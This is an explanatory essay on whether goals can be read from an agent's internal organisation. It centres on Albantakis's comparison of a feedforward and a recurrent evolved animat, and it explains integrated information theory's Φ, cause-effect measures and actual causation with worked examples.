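# Can an Agent's Goals Be Read from Its Internal Organisation? The Debate over Animats

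## Two simulated organisms that solve the same task with different wiring

An animat is a simulated organism with sensors, motors and a small network between them that acts in a simulated environment. Researchers build animats to study how adaptive behaviour can arise from simple parts. In *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), Larissa Albantakis used them to ask what it takes for a system to have goals. She compared two animats that had evolved in the same world of falling blocks, where the task was to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. Both perform the task perfectly. In one, signals run only from the sensors towards the motors. In the other, two inner elements also feed back to each other. Does either animat want to catch the small blocks? If one could want this while the other does not, what about their wiring would explain the difference?

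Albantakis, who works on consciousness at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, claimed that the second animat has a property necessary for having goals and that the first animat lacks it. She did not conclude that the second animat has goals.

### Artificial animals and Markov Brains

The word "animat" goes back to Wilson's *Knowledge Growth in an Artificial Animal* (1986). Wilson wanted to study intelligence "at a primitive level". He held that the essence of intelligence shows in animals surviving in real environments, so we could learn something about it from even a very simple simulated animal if the simulation reflected the animal's survival problem. By September 1990 the idea had drawn enough people for a conference in Paris. Meyer and Wilson collected 62 papers from ethology, robotics, artificial intelligence and neighbouring fields in the conference proceedings, *From Animals to Animats*.

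Unlike Wilson's animat, which learned during its lifetime, each animat in this debate keeps the same network from its first trial to its last, and the networks change only between generations. These networks are called Markov Brains. *Markov Brains* (2017), a technical introduction, describes them as evolvable networks of individual computing components, in contrast to the uniform layers of a conventional artificial neural network. The components are logic gates, which read the states of some elements and set the states of others. A genome encodes each gate's wiring and function, so a mutation can alter either.

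A gate can be probabilistic, with a table that gives the chance of each output for each combination of inputs. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) allowed only probabilities of 0 and 1 in this table for an earlier block-catching task, which makes the gates deterministic. Albantakis's animats also use deterministic gates. Each element is on or off, and the network's current state and sensor input together determine its next state.

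### The world of falling blocks

The experiment predates the essay by three years. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) built a world 16 units wide and 36 units high, whose left and right edges join, so a block that leaves one side re-enters on the other. In each trial, one block starts from one of 16 positions at the top and moves one unit down and one unit sideways at every time step, always in the same direction.

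The animat occupies three units of the bottom row, with a sensor at each end and a one-unit blind spot between them. A sensor is on when any part of a block is directly above it, at any height. One motor moves the animat one unit left and the other moves it one unit right; if both or neither are on, it stays still. When the block reaches the bottom after 36 steps, the trial counts as a catch if the block and animat overlap by at least one unit, and otherwise as an avoidance. "Catch" refers only to this overlap, so even a motionless animat catches any block that lands on it.

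In the version of the task that produced the two famous animats, the blocks to catch have size 1 and the blocks to avoid have size 3. Only a size-3 block directly overhead can turn both sensors on, so that reading is enough to identify the block's size. All other readings are ambiguous. A single active sensor may mean a small block or the edge of a large one, and two silent sensors may mean that a small block is over the blind spot. To detect the direction of drift, the animat also has to compare readings from at least two successive steps, so it must keep a trace of the earlier reading. It does this with hidden elements, which are neither sensors nor motors. An animat can have up to four of them.

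The experimenters allowed no feedback into the sensors and none from the motors to the hidden elements. Any loop in an animat's network must therefore lie among its hidden elements.

### How the networks evolve

Each run starts with 100 animats that have no connections. An animat's genome is a string of 1,000 to 20,000 numbers, each between 0 and 255. A gene begins wherever the number 42 comes directly before 213, and the numbers that follow specify one gate: how many inputs and outputs it has (up to four of each), which elements they connect to, and what output each combination of inputs produces. A given pair of numbers occurs by chance only once in 65,536 pairs, so Marstaller and colleagues had planted four of these start markers in their first genomes to speed up evolution. The 2014 experiment left them out. Evolution was slower as a result, but no animat started with wiring that selection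 had not shaped.

In every generation the program puts each animat through 128 trials, which cover all 16 starting positions, both directions of drift and both block sizes. An animat's fitness *F* is the fraction of trials that it gets right. The program converts this into a score

S = 1.02^(128 × F),

so that each correct trial multiplies the score by 1.02. It then draws the 100 members of the next generation at random, with probabilities proportional to *S*, and may draw one animat several times and another not at all. The pressure is gentle. By this formula a perfect animat is about 22% more likely to be drawn than one that makes ten errors, and nothing guarantees the best animat a place.

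The copies then mutate. Each number in the genome has a 0.5% chance of being replaced by a random one. The genome also has a 2% chance of losing a stretch of 16 to 512 numbers and a 5% chance of gaining a duplicate of such a stretch at a random location. Animats don't reproduce sexually, so each has one parent and its ancestors form a single line back to the start. Each run lasts 60,000 generations. Albantakis and colleagues performed 50 runs for each task and followed one line of descent in each. They also note that existing networks fall apart within 1,000 generations when selection is random, so the wiring persists only while selection favours higher scores.

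On the forum of FQxI, the institute that ran the competition Albantakis wrote her essay for, a reader asked how an animat with no connections could start with a fitness of 47% when it can neither sense nor move. Albantakis replied that such an animat sits still, so some of the blocks it should catch land on it and some of those it should avoid miss it. To score zero, an animat would have to catch every large block and avoid every small one, which takes as much discrimination as a perfect score.

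The number can be checked against the rules of the world. A motionless animat covers 3 of the 16 columns, so it catches a block of size 1 from 3 of the 16 starting positions and avoids a block of size 3 from 11. That makes 14 correct trials in 32, or about 44%. If the blocks to avoid have size 2, as in another version of the task, the total is 15 in 32, just under 47%, which is probably where her figure comes from. In both cases the starting score reflects the geometry of the world, not any ability of the animat. A low score also doesn't kill any animats. The population stays at 100, and while all its members do equally badly, they have the same chance of leaving offspring, until a mutation adds a first useful connection.

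### Two perfect solvers

At the end of the 50 runs on "catch size 1, avoid size 3", average fitness was about 94%, and 13 lines had reached 100%. The best animat with a single hidden element got 118 of the 128 trials right, so a perfect score seems to require at least two hidden elements. The 13 perfect lines were split almost evenly between the two designs, as 6 had evolved feedback between hidden elements and 7 had not. Feedback becomes more common when the task requires more memory.

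For her essay, Albantakis chose one feedforward and one recurrent animat, each with two hidden elements. In the feedforward animat, signals run one way, from sensors to motors. In the recurrent animat, the two hidden elements feed back to each other, so the state of each helps determine the other's state at the next step. Neither network is unusual. All 7 perfect lines without feedback arrived at the same working diagram, and 5 of the 6 with feedback shared another, although the logic functions and resulting behaviour differed in all six.

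The "feedforward" animat has memory, as the task requires, though this is easy to miss in the essay. Albantakis and colleagues reported in 2014 that each of its hidden elements has a self-loop, which means that the element's own previous state is among its inputs. On their analysis, a self-loop does not count as integration, because a single element has no parts that could constrain one another. Both animats retain something of the past, but only the recurrent one has a pair of elements that affect each other.

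Both animats reach the right result in every trial, but they may move differently to get there. Albantakis calls the two networks "very similar" in dynamics and function but does not call them identical.

Selection acted only on fitness, and the ancestries of the two animats show that fitness could improve whether feedback between hidden elements was gained or lost. In the line that led to the recurrent animat, fitness stayed at 87.5% for some 40,000 generations without any such feedback. Feedback appears in the record at generation 51,712, and fitness was perfect by generation 52,224. In the line that led to the feedforward animat, fitness first rose together with integration, around generation 9,216. By generation 13,824 the feedback had disappeared, and its loss brought a jump in fitness.

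### A goal for whom?

Anyone who watches one of these animats for a while will be inclined to say that it is trying to catch the small blocks and avoid the large ones. Albantakis grants that this description fits the behaviour perfectly, which is to be expected because the experimenters wrote that rule into the selection procedure. The behaviour can also be described completely without mentioning goals. The network has at most eight elements, each on or off, and therefore at most 256 states. Anyone who has its logic tables can work out what it will do next, step by step, for as long as they like. A description between these two levels might say that the animat first works out the size and direction of a block and then follows it or moves away. That is a fair summary of some trials, but no such description covers every starting condition or every evolved solution.

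Albantakis asks whether saying that an animat is trying to do something describes anything in the animat itself. An *extrinsic goal* is one that an observer or designer uses to describe a system. An *intrinsic goal* is one that means something for the system itself. Catching small blocks is equally an extrinsic goal of both animats. Extrinsic goals can guide an observer to real causes. As Albantakis points out, someone who sees an antelope running away would be wise to suspect a lion. But describing a system by an extrinsic goal leaves open whether that goal matters to anything except the observer.

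One might hope to settle the matter by looking inside the network for a representation of the blocks. Marstaller and colleagues had a measure for this,

R = H(E : M | S),

the information that the internal states *M* share with chosen features of the environment *E*, such as the size and direction of a block, beyond what the sensors *S* already supply at that moment. A simple camera scores zero, however many pixels it records, because it only copies its input. In evolving animats *R* tends to rise along with fitness. The amounts are small, however: even animats with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits on a similar task. For Albantakis the trouble goes deeper than the size of the number. An investigator has to choose which features of the world go into *E*, and a correlation between those features and the network's states is informative to the investigator. It does not show that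 the network's own workings depend on it. She concludes that information of this kind cannot establish an intrinsic goal, and that one must examine what the parts of the network do to each other. A critic can stop her one step earlier and deny that "for the system itself" means anything over and above what a good description captures. Much of the later dispute is about that phrase.

Whether a system has goals is a separate question from which goals it has. Even if the recurrent animat had a goal of its own, it would not follow that the goal concerned small blocks. Albantakis estimates that its two hidden elements could at best specify something like "this way, not that way" and "same" or "different", which is far from distinguishing food from danger. Conversely, we know which goal the experimenters imposed on the feedforward animat, but this does not tell us whether the animat has any goal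 of its own. Her criterion addresses only whether a system has goals, and it is a necessary condition, so passing it does not show that a system has intrinsic goals. She judges that the animats that pass are still far from being agents with intrinsic goals and intentions.

### The 2017 competition and the views it brought together

Albantakis wrote her essay for "Wandering Towards a Goal", the 2017 essay competition of the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI). She shared first prize with the physicist Carlo Rovelli, for *Meaning and Intentionality = Information + Evolution*, and Jochen Szangolies, for *Von Neumann Minds*. Ines Samengo won one of the third prizes with *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*. Simon DeDeo, another third-prize winner, told Albantakis on the forum that her approach was unusual. He wrote that many biologists follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett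 in explaining goal-directed behaviour as the product of selection, and speak of goals because it helps them make predictions, whereas she looked for goals in the causal powers of a system's insides. Albantakis replied that he had captured the essence of her essay.

There are now four competing views of what goals require in cases like these two animats. Albantakis holds that only a system whose parts constrain one another as a whole can have intrinsic goals. She measures this with Φ (phi), a quantity from integrated information theory, which is a theory of consciousness. When she answered questions about the essay, she was already planning to develop a closely related view, which concerns how far the agent, rather than its surroundings, caused each of its actions. Others hold that goals belong to an observer's description of a system, so the two animats have an equal claim to a goal if the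 description works equally well for both. The fourth view traces goals either to a history of selection, which both animats have, or to the activity by which a living thing maintains itself, which neither animat performs.

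## The view that goals require an integrated causal structure

Albantakis argues that a goal can mean something for a system only if it lies in the constraints that the system's parts place on one another, and only if those parts form a single whole. She argues this largely by elimination. She holds that correlations between a network and its surroundings are useful to an observer, but that the network has no access to them. That leaves the network's causal structure, which she describes with measures from integrated information theory (IIT). By these measures, the two hidden elements of the recurrent animat form a whole, but no set of elements in the feedforward animat does.

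### Why she rejects correlations with the world

One tool she rejects is the representation measure *R* = H(*E* : *M* | *S*), which measures how much information the internal states *M*, including the motors, carry about the environment *E* beyond what the sensor readings *S* provide. Suppose one sensor is on and the block is equally likely to be drifting left or right. If a hidden element is on whenever the block drifts left and off whenever it drifts right, its state indicates the block's direction, which the sensors do not, so *R* is 1 bit.

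Marstaller and colleagues calculated *R* in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* by putting an evolved animat through its trials, recording the state of the network and the world at every step, and counting how often each combination occurred. They reduced the 1,600 possible states of their world to four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor is on, whether the block is to the left or right, whether it is large or small, and which way it is drifting. They admit that they chose these features because they considered them important. Across 200 evolved Markov Brains, *R* had a rank correlation of 0.55 with fitness. They found no such correlation across 200 artificial neural networks that evolved on the same task.

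The figure of about 0.6 bits that Albantakis cites is low, since block size and direction of drift alone could take up to 2 bits to specify. When a reader on the FQxI forum asked about the number, she replied that it only mattered that it was below 1 bit, which is too little to represent every relevant feature, even in animats that perform well. This argument carries limited weight because *R* leaves out whatever the sensors already supply and averages over whole trials, including the early steps, when the animat has had little chance to gather information. Marstaller and colleagues also found that internal states carried more information about the world two steps earlier than about its current state. An animat could therefore have a low *R* and still have the right information when it needs to move.

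The other method she considers is decoding. Neuroscientists train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to predict from recorded brain activity what a subject is seeing. The better it predicts, the more information the activity contained about the stimulus. One could similarly train a program to guess the size of the block from the states of an animat's hidden elements.

Neither method shows that the network uses the information. A hidden element might track the size of the block perfectly but have no outgoing connections. Marstaller and colleagues describe a knock-out test that can detect such cases. Experimenters force an element permanently on or off, and if fitness does not change, the element is inert. Combining *R* with knock-outs would answer the objection if it were only that the network might not use the information.

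Her deeper objection is that a correlation between a system and the world depends on something outside the system. She gives the example of a neuron that fires whenever a person sees a picture of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The neuron receives only electrical signals from other neurons, and nothing in those signals amounts to "Jennifer Aniston". A researcher who can see both the picture and the neuron can establish the correlation, but the neuron cannot, and the rest of the brain cannot establish it from the neuron's activity. Albantakis adds in a footnote that her point would hold even if the features for *R* could be picked out without an observer.

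Another reason *R* cannot reveal where goals come from is that the explanation would be circular. Marstaller and colleagues distinguish representation from mere copying partly on the ground that what a system represents depends on its goals, so representation cannot then explain why the system has those goals.

### Cause information and effect information

If information is to matter to the network, Albantakis argues, it has to be physically present in it. Some mechanism must be in one of at least two possible states, and which state it is in must make a difference to other mechanisms. A mechanism in this sense is a single element or a group of elements acting jointly. She measures the difference that a mechanism *M* makes within a system *Z* with two quantities. Cause information (*ci*) is how far the mechanism's present state *m*ₜ narrows down the states that the system could have been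 in one step earlier. Effect information (*ei*) is how far it narrows down the states that can come next:

ci(M = mₜ) = D( p(zₜ₋₁ | mₜ), p(zₜ₋₁) )

ei(M = mₜ) = D( p(zₜ₊₁ | mₜ), p(zₜ₊₁) )

Here *z*ₜ₋₁ ranges over the system's possible past states and *z*ₜ₊₁ over its possible future states. *D* is a distance between two probability distributions, one that takes the mechanism's state into account and one that does not.

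The baseline for the past, p(zₜ₋₁), gives every state the same probability. This corresponds to an experiment in which someone sets the network into each of its possible states equally often and records what follows. Watching the animat play would be less reliable, because two elements might always switch on together when a third drives both. From observation alone, one of the two might seem to influence the other, but setting one on and the other off would show that it doesn't. For the future baseline, the experimenter feeds each element independent random inputs. Future states are still not all equally likely, since an OR gate with two random inputs, for instance, will be on three times out of four.

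This procedure counts what the network would do in states that the animat may never enter during its life, so *ci* and *ei* depend partly on events that never happen. Albantakis accepts this drawback because she wants to know whether one state always leads to another or only sometimes, and the states that occur in the falling-block world are not enough to determine that.

An AND gate with two inputs shows how the measure works. Call the gate A and its inputs B and C. A switches on only if B and C were both on at the previous step. With nothing known about A, the inputs could have been 00, 01, 10 or 11, each with probability 1/4. If A is now on, they must have been 11. If A is off, this rules out only 11 and leaves three equally likely possibilities. With relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, the cause information is

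A on: log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits

A off: log₂(1/3 ÷ 1/4) ≈ 0.415 bits.

The gate constrains its past in both states, but far more tightly when it is on. With three inputs the contrast would be greater, since a gate that is on would leave one possibility out of eight and a gate that is off would leave seven.

Relative entropy is only an illustration here, although *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) did use it for an earlier version of IIT. Albantakis's essay relies on the third version, which *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) set out with a different measure, the "earth mover's distance". This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability between two states takes more work when more of their elements differ. By this measure the AND gate scores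 1 when it is on and 1/3 when it is off. Later versions of the theory use other measures, such as the one that *Mechanism Integrated Information* (Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues, 2021) adopted.

Oizumi and colleagues count only the smaller of a mechanism's cause information and effect information. An element that receives signals from the system but sends none back has zero effect information, so it scores zero even if an observer could learn a lot from it about the system's past. Their reason is that its state makes no difference to the rest of the system.

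A system's cause-effect structure is the set of all its mechanisms, together with the past and future states that each one constrains. Albantakis holds that this structure contains all the information that is causally relevant within the system. She argues that any goal that is meaningful from the system's own perspective must therefore be found in this structure: "if there is no mechanism for it, it does not matter to the system".

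### Knowing and being

Anyone who calculates the cause information of an AND gate compares its actual state with the alternatives and consults its logic table. Since the gate itself does neither, in what sense does the information exist for the system?

Albantakis replies that the system does not have this information in the way an observer does. A system cannot hold information about both its whole present state and the other states it might have been in. It can have memories, but every memory has to be part of its present physical state. A reader on the FQxI forum suggested that self-awareness might be a counterexample, since people notice when they are in a bad mood. Albantakis answered that her claim concerned the entire current state, not just part of it.

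She therefore distinguishes knowing from being. A system's cause-effect structure specifies what it is to be that system in that state, rather than something the system knows, and any intrinsic meaning has to come from this structure. She told another reader that the distribution that picks out 11 is what it means to be an AND gate that is on. She called this "a very impoverished notion of semantics". Richer meaning would have to come from many such constraints together. A mechanism that responds to apples could not mean "apple" by itself, because the meaning of "apple" depends on other meanings, such as "fruit", "food" and "not vegetable".

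The distinction avoids a regress. If a state had meaning only because some inner reader knew what it stood for, we would have to explain how the reader's own states got their meaning. But the distinction also makes it harder to say why *R* fails where cause information succeeds. On the FQxI forum, Albantakis wrote that any measure that compares several states of a system is "necessarily not intrinsic", and cause information compares many possible states. She can reply that the observer only does the calculation and the constraint belongs to the system, just as a bridge can bear ten tonnes even if nobody has calculated this and no such load ever crosses it.

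A defender of *R* can say much the same, since the correlation between a hidden element and a block's drift also holds whether or not anyone calculates it. The remaining difference is that cause information refers only to the system's own elements, whereas *R* refers partly to the world. Her case against representation therefore depends on the premise that nothing outside a system can help make its states meaningful for it.

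### When several elements form one system

Albantakis argues that a goal can be meaningful for a system only if there is a single system and something other than an observer's choice fixes its borders. A cause-effect structure is not enough, because an observer can draw a border around any group of elements and list the constraints inside it. Physical laws describe how states follow one another but do not mark where an agent ends and its environment begins.

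Balduzzi and Tononi illustrate the problem with the sensor chip of a digital camera. A chip with a million light detectors, each on or off, has 2^1,000,000 possible states, so an observer can learn a great deal from it. But the detectors do not interact, so the chip counts as one thing only because people treat it as one. If someone cut it into a million pieces, each piece would respond to light as before, and the camera would work no differently.

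The same test, cutting a system and seeing what is lost, distinguishes two very small networks. In a one-way chain, element A receives its input from outside and element B copies A's previous state. If both are now on, A must have been on one step earlier, because B copied it. A's current state adds no information about the earlier state of either element, because it was set from outside the chain. This leaves two of the four possible past states, which is 1 bit of information. *Qualia*, a paper on an early version of IIT, uses this chain as a model of a simple light detector.

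In a copying pair, A and B each copy the other's previous state. If A is now on and B is off, then one step earlier A was off and B was on. Only one of the four possible past states remains, so the pair generates 2 bits of information, the value Balduzzi and Tononi give.

To cut a connection, Oizumi and colleagues replace its signals with random noise. They cut in one direction at a time, try every way of doing so, and keep the cut that does the least damage. With two elements there are only two cuts to try:

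| Information about the past | One-way chain | Copying pair |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| After cutting A to B | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| After cutting B to A | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Loss from the least damaging cut | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Cutting from B to A removes no information from the chain, because no signal travels in that direction, but cutting the pair in either direction removes half of its information.

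This result depends on cutting in one direction at a time. If one separated A and B completely, the chain would lose its single bit too. In 2008 Balduzzi and Tononi compared a whole system with its parts acting independently and reported that feedforward networks can reach high values of integrated information, though inefficiently. In the 2014 version such networks always score zero. The verdict on the feedforward animat therefore depends on how one defines integration, and Oizumi and colleagues defend their definition with an analogy. A clerk who types up recordings of board meetings is affected by the board, but he is not part of it if he cannot give it feedback. A clerk who prints the agenda and gets no feedback from the board about it is not part of the board either. The analogy makes a fair case about membership, but it doesn't establish whether having a goal requires membership of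 this kind.

The calculation has more steps for larger systems. It treats every element and every combination of elements as a possible mechanism, which gives 15 candidates for four elements. A combination counts only if its members jointly constrain both the past and the future in a way that they do not separately. Suppose that two gates read the same four inputs. One is on when an even number of inputs was on, and the other when more than half were. If both gates are on, all four inputs must have been on, which one cannot infer from either gate alone. To count, the pair must also have a joint effect, for example on an AND gate that reads both.

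The mechanisms that survive make up the set's cause-effect structure. One then tries every one-way cut of the set and measures how much of the structure each cut destroys. The smallest loss is Φ (phi), the set's integrated information. One repeats this for every other set of elements in the network. A set is a *complex* if its Φ is higher than that of any set overlapping it, so a larger set with some integrated information is not a complex if a smaller set within it has more. Oizumi and colleagues impose this rule to avoid counting any cause twice. For Albantakis, the rule also defines borders that the laws of physics do not specify, since the network's wiring and logic determine where Φ is highest.

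Albantakis and colleagues prevented feedback to the sensors and from the motors by resetting both at every time step. No signal therefore runs from the rest of the network to a sensor, or from a motor to the rest of the network, so cutting in that direction destroys nothing. This excludes sensors and motors from any complex, and only the hidden elements can belong to one.

A critic might object that the motors do feed back, but indirectly. When an animat moves, its position under the block changes, and so does its next sensor reading. Both animats are part of such a loop. This loop does not count towards Φ because Oizumi and colleagues hold everything outside the candidate set fixed during the analysis. That is reasonable if the question is how the network affects itself, but it would be a poor choice if goals belonged to the whole cycle of sensing and acting.

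### The verdict on the two animats

Oizumi and colleagues point out that wherever an observer draws the border of a one-way network, the first layer inside it has no causes within the system and the last layer has no effects there. Removing these layers leaves a smaller one-way network with the same problem, and so on until nothing is left. In the feedforward animat, removing the sensors and motors leaves two hidden elements with no feedback between them. Their self-loops do not count as integration, so Φ is zero for every set of elements. Albantakis calls such a network a cascade of switches, around which any border would be arbitrary.

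In the recurrent animat, each hidden element constrains the other, as in the copying pair, while both also receive signals from the sensors. Cutting the connection between them in either direction destroys some of this constraint, so Φ is above zero and the two elements form a complex. Albantakis describes the complex as "a 'brain' within the Markov Brain" and calls it causally autonomous to some degree, because its parts constrain one another over and above outside influences.

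The entity that could have goals, on her analysis, is therefore much smaller than the one an observer attributes them to. An observer who says that the recurrent animat is trying to catch a block means the whole animat, including its sensors and motors. But on her analysis, only the pair of hidden elements has borders of its own. These elements never touch a block, and the sensors are part of their outside world.

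A forum reader named Rajiv thought that autonomy required at least some indeterminism, which would rule it out in a network whose every step follows from fixed rules. Albantakis answered that the full state of the world does determine what happens next, but that her notion of autonomy concerns which parts of that state constrain which others. Some constraints on a subsystem come from inside it and others from outside, and this distinction holds even if everything is predictable. Randomness inside the system would only weaken the constraints between its parts. This sense of "autonomy" is clear and measurable but modest, since it includes nothing about choosing or being able to act otherwise.

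Albantakis also makes only modest claims about what the recurrent animat has gained. Its core has at most three mechanisms. Each of the two hidden elements is one, and the pair together is a third if their joint constraints do not reduce to their separate ones. She writes that intrinsic goals "certainly require an enormous amount of mechanisms", but leaves open what kind of cause-effect structure they would require and in which environments it might evolve.

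A core this small can specify little, as a comparison by Oizumi and colleagues shows. They describe a light detector made of two elements that feed back to each other. It has a Φ of 1, and IIT counts it as minimally conscious, which many readers will see as a reason to doubt the theory. The same two elements wired to a temperature sensor would have exactly the same cause-effect structure, so nothing in that structure distinguishes light from heat. The structure of the recurrent animat's core may likewise not be specific to blocks.

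Integration is thus necessary on her view but far from sufficient. Her verdict also does not depend on how well either animat performs. Oizumi and colleagues themselves showed that a one-way network, built by a method called unfolding, can reproduce the behaviour of an integrated one over a limited number of steps.

### From what is available to the system to what its goals are

The boldest step in the argument goes from the claim that only the cause-effect structure is available to a system to the claim that its goals must lie in that structure. Rajiv, who went through the essay almost sentence by sentence on the FQxI forum, called this conclusion accurate. He objected to a later sentence, in which Albantakis writes that the cause-effect structure of an autonomous entity describes what it means to be that entity from its own perspective. "There is a big leap here," he wrote. He thought the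 claim might be true, but that the essay did not explain why or how. He argued that an element has information at most about the states of the elements connected to it, and he could not see how these bits of information would combine into a meaning.

Albantakis replied, "I completely agree." She was claiming only that something like intrinsic meaning obviously exists for humans, and that it could arise only from the system's cause-effect structure, unless one is a dualist and takes the mind to be separate from the physical world. She granted that her essay did not satisfactorily explain where or how meaning is found in that structure.

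Her reply turns the argument into one by elimination. Such an argument can be sound without explaining how the remaining option works, but it must consider every alternative, and hers leaves some out. Someone who rejects dualism can hold that a system's goals depend partly on its history or its relations to its surroundings, which are as physical as its wiring. Similarly, whether a banknote is genuine depends on who printed it, even though a perfect forgery may be identical in every fibre. To exclude goals of this kind, she needs the further premise that whatever gives a system a goal must be available to the system at the time it has the goal.

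How plausible this premise is depends on what one means by a goal. If a goal is something the system experiences, the premise is quite plausible, because it is hard to see how a difference in the distant past could change what someone feels now if everything inside them is the same. Albantakis seems to have this sense in mind, as she writes of the structure required "to experience goals". If a goal is whatever explains why a system keeps bringing about a certain result, the premise has much less support. In the same exchange, Rajiv suggested that every physical object could be said to have the goal of following the path of least action, a general principle of mechanics. Albantakis agreed that this would not be an intrinsic goal and compared it to an animat's perfect fitness, which can be reached without meaning anything to the animat. The comparison explains her distinction but does not show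 that only intrinsic goals are real.

Even if the premise is granted, it does not distinguish the two animats, because the hidden elements of the feedforward animat also have causes and effects, so it too has mechanisms in which a goal might lie. Only the requirement of integration excludes the feedforward animat, and that requirement needs its own defence. In IIT it comes from reflection on experience. Oizumi and colleagues give the example of seeing the word "SONO" in the middle of a page, which is a single experience rather than one of "SO" beside one of "NO". They infer that the physical basis of an experience must be equally indivisible. Anyone who thinks of goals as experiences therefore has reason to apply the requirement to goals, but this reasoning gives no such reason to someone who attributes a goal to a chess program without supposing that it experiences anything.

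Albantakis also gives a reason that does not mention experience. A goal can be meaningful "for the system itself" only if there is such a system, and she finds only observer-drawn borders around the feedforward network. But parts can also form a unit without causal integration. A single genome encodes each animat's whole network, including its sensors and motors, and the network succeeds or fails, and is copied or discarded, as a unit. This gives both animats the same border. She could reply that this border exists only because the experimenters wrote the rules of selection, and that nothing inside the network depends on it. That reply works for an artificial world like this one, but it is weaker for living organisms, because no experimenter drew their borders.

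## The view that an agent must be the cause of its own actions

Φ describes a network in a given state, whether or not the network is acting. A different criterion concerns the cause of a single action. When an animat steps left, the cause at the previous time step may be a sensor reading, the state of a hidden element, or the two together. The more the cause lies in the hidden elements, the more the action comes from the agent itself rather than its surroundings. A system whose sensors determined every move could not act on a goal of its own, even if it had one.

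Albantakis pairs this criterion with integration. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019), which she co-wrote, cites her essay for a possible definition of an agent. An agent must be an open physical system with stable causal borders that it defines and maintains itself, and it must be capable of actions that originate within it. Integration relates to the borders, but a system without it can still meet the condition on actions. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) describes an evolved agent with a Φ of zero whose hidden elements still contribute a large share of the causes of its movements.

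The feedforward animat is probably in a similar position. Its hidden elements hold the memory that its task requires, and they can help only by influencing the motors. So this criterion is unlikely to separate the two animats as sharply as Φ does.

### Finding the cause of a single event

*What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) provides the method for finding such causes. It distinguishes general causal tendencies from actual causes. An actual cause is the earlier event that brought about a particular later event. The paper's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go. One can ask whether a certain formation typically leads AlphaGo to invade, or which part of the board led it to make a particular move. A complete record of the program's parameters and states does not answer the second question, because it includes everything that came before the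 move without showing what caused it.

Take an event *y*, such as a motor being on, and a candidate cause *x*, which is the state of one or more elements one step earlier. The strength of the causal link is

α(x, y) = log₂( π(x | y) ÷ π(x | y)_cut ).

Here π(x | y) is the probability that those elements were in state *x*, given that *y* followed. As with cause information, the calculation starts by treating every earlier state of the network as equally probable. The denominator is the same probability after a cut. If *y* is the joint state of several elements, the cut divides them into groups that no longer act together, and the formula uses whichever cut makes the least difference. If *y* is the state of a single element, the only cut severs it from *x*, and the denominator is the probability of *x* when nothing is known about *y*.

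The actual cause of *y* is the candidate with the highest α. If a smaller set of elements scores as high as a larger set that contains it, the smaller one is the cause. If no candidate scores above zero, *y* has no actual cause within the network.

Suppose that a motor is an AND gate fed by one sensor and one hidden element. Both were on, and the motor is now on. The event is the state of a single element, so the cut severs the motor from its inputs. Once we know that the motor is on, each candidate below has a probability of 1:

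sensor on: log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit

hidden element on: log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit

both on: log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits.

The actual cause is therefore the pair, with a strength of 2 bits. Under most earlier accounts, the sensor and the hidden element would be two separate causes, since the motor would have stayed off without either one. Albantakis and colleagues allow each event at most one actual cause, though that cause may involve several elements.

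The result changes if the sensor was on but the hidden element was off, so that the motor stayed off. Three of the four input states keep an AND gate off, and the hidden element is off in two of them. The probability that it was off rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The probability that the sensor was on falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the sensor did not help keep the motor off, and the hidden element was the only cause. An animat with this motor can therefore fail to respond to a block overhead because of its internal state alone.

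The cause also depends on what the gate would have done with other inputs. In each row of this table, the sensor and the hidden element were both on and the motor is now on, so only the type of gate differs.

| The motor switches on if | Actual cause | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| both inputs are on (AND) | both inputs together | 2 bits |
| at least one input is on (OR) | one of the two, undetermined which | 0.415 bits |
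| the inputs match | both inputs together | 1 bit |
| the hidden element is on or the sensor is off | the hidden element | 0.415 bits |

A recording of only these states would be the same all four times. With the OR gate, the sensor and the hidden element are symmetrical and either alone would have been enough to produce the action, so there is no answer to whether the action came from inside.

### Causes of causes in evolved animats

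Juel and colleagues applied this method to animats in the world of falling blocks. At each step they looked for the cause of each motor's state and of the joint state of both motors, so one action can have up to three causes. When a cause included both sensors and hidden elements, they divided its strength equally among the elements. In the AND example, the sensor and the hidden element get 1 bit each. Albantakis later divided the strength using Shapley values, a game-theory measure of each group member's average contribution.

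One of their animats moves right at time step 15. A sensor and a hidden element together cause its first motor to be off, with a strength of 1.415 bits. The same sensor and two other hidden elements cause its second motor to be on, with a strength of 0.415 bits. The joint state of the two motors has that same cause, with a strength of another 0.415 bits. Dividing each strength equally among the elements in the cause assigns about 1.26 of the 2.245 bits, or 56%, to hidden elements. The animat's other sensor is directly connected to both motors but is not among the causes of this move. When the animat moves right again at step 32, that sensor is among the causes. A wiring diagram would not show this difference, since the wiring is the same at both steps.

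An action's immediate cause is only the last link in a chain. To trace the chain back, Juel and colleagues took all the elements that were among the causes of an action and looked for what had caused their states one step earlier, then did the same for the elements they found. They stopped when only sensors were left, or after 15 steps. A long chain means that influences on the action had been circulating inside the animat for some time.

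They compared three conditions, with 50 separately evolved populations in each and 30,000 generations per population:

| Condition | Blocks to catch | Blocks to avoid | Sensors | Populations reaching at least 80% fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | size 1 | size 3 | 2 | 49 of 50 |
| One sensor | size 1 | size 3 | 1 | 11 of 50 |
| Hard task | sizes 1 and 4 | sizes 2 and 3 | 2 | 48 of 50 |

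The one-sensor condition and the hard task require more memory than the baseline because the animat must combine readings from several steps to recognise which blocks to catch. Juel and colleagues expected hidden elements to contribute more to actions in both conditions than in the baseline.

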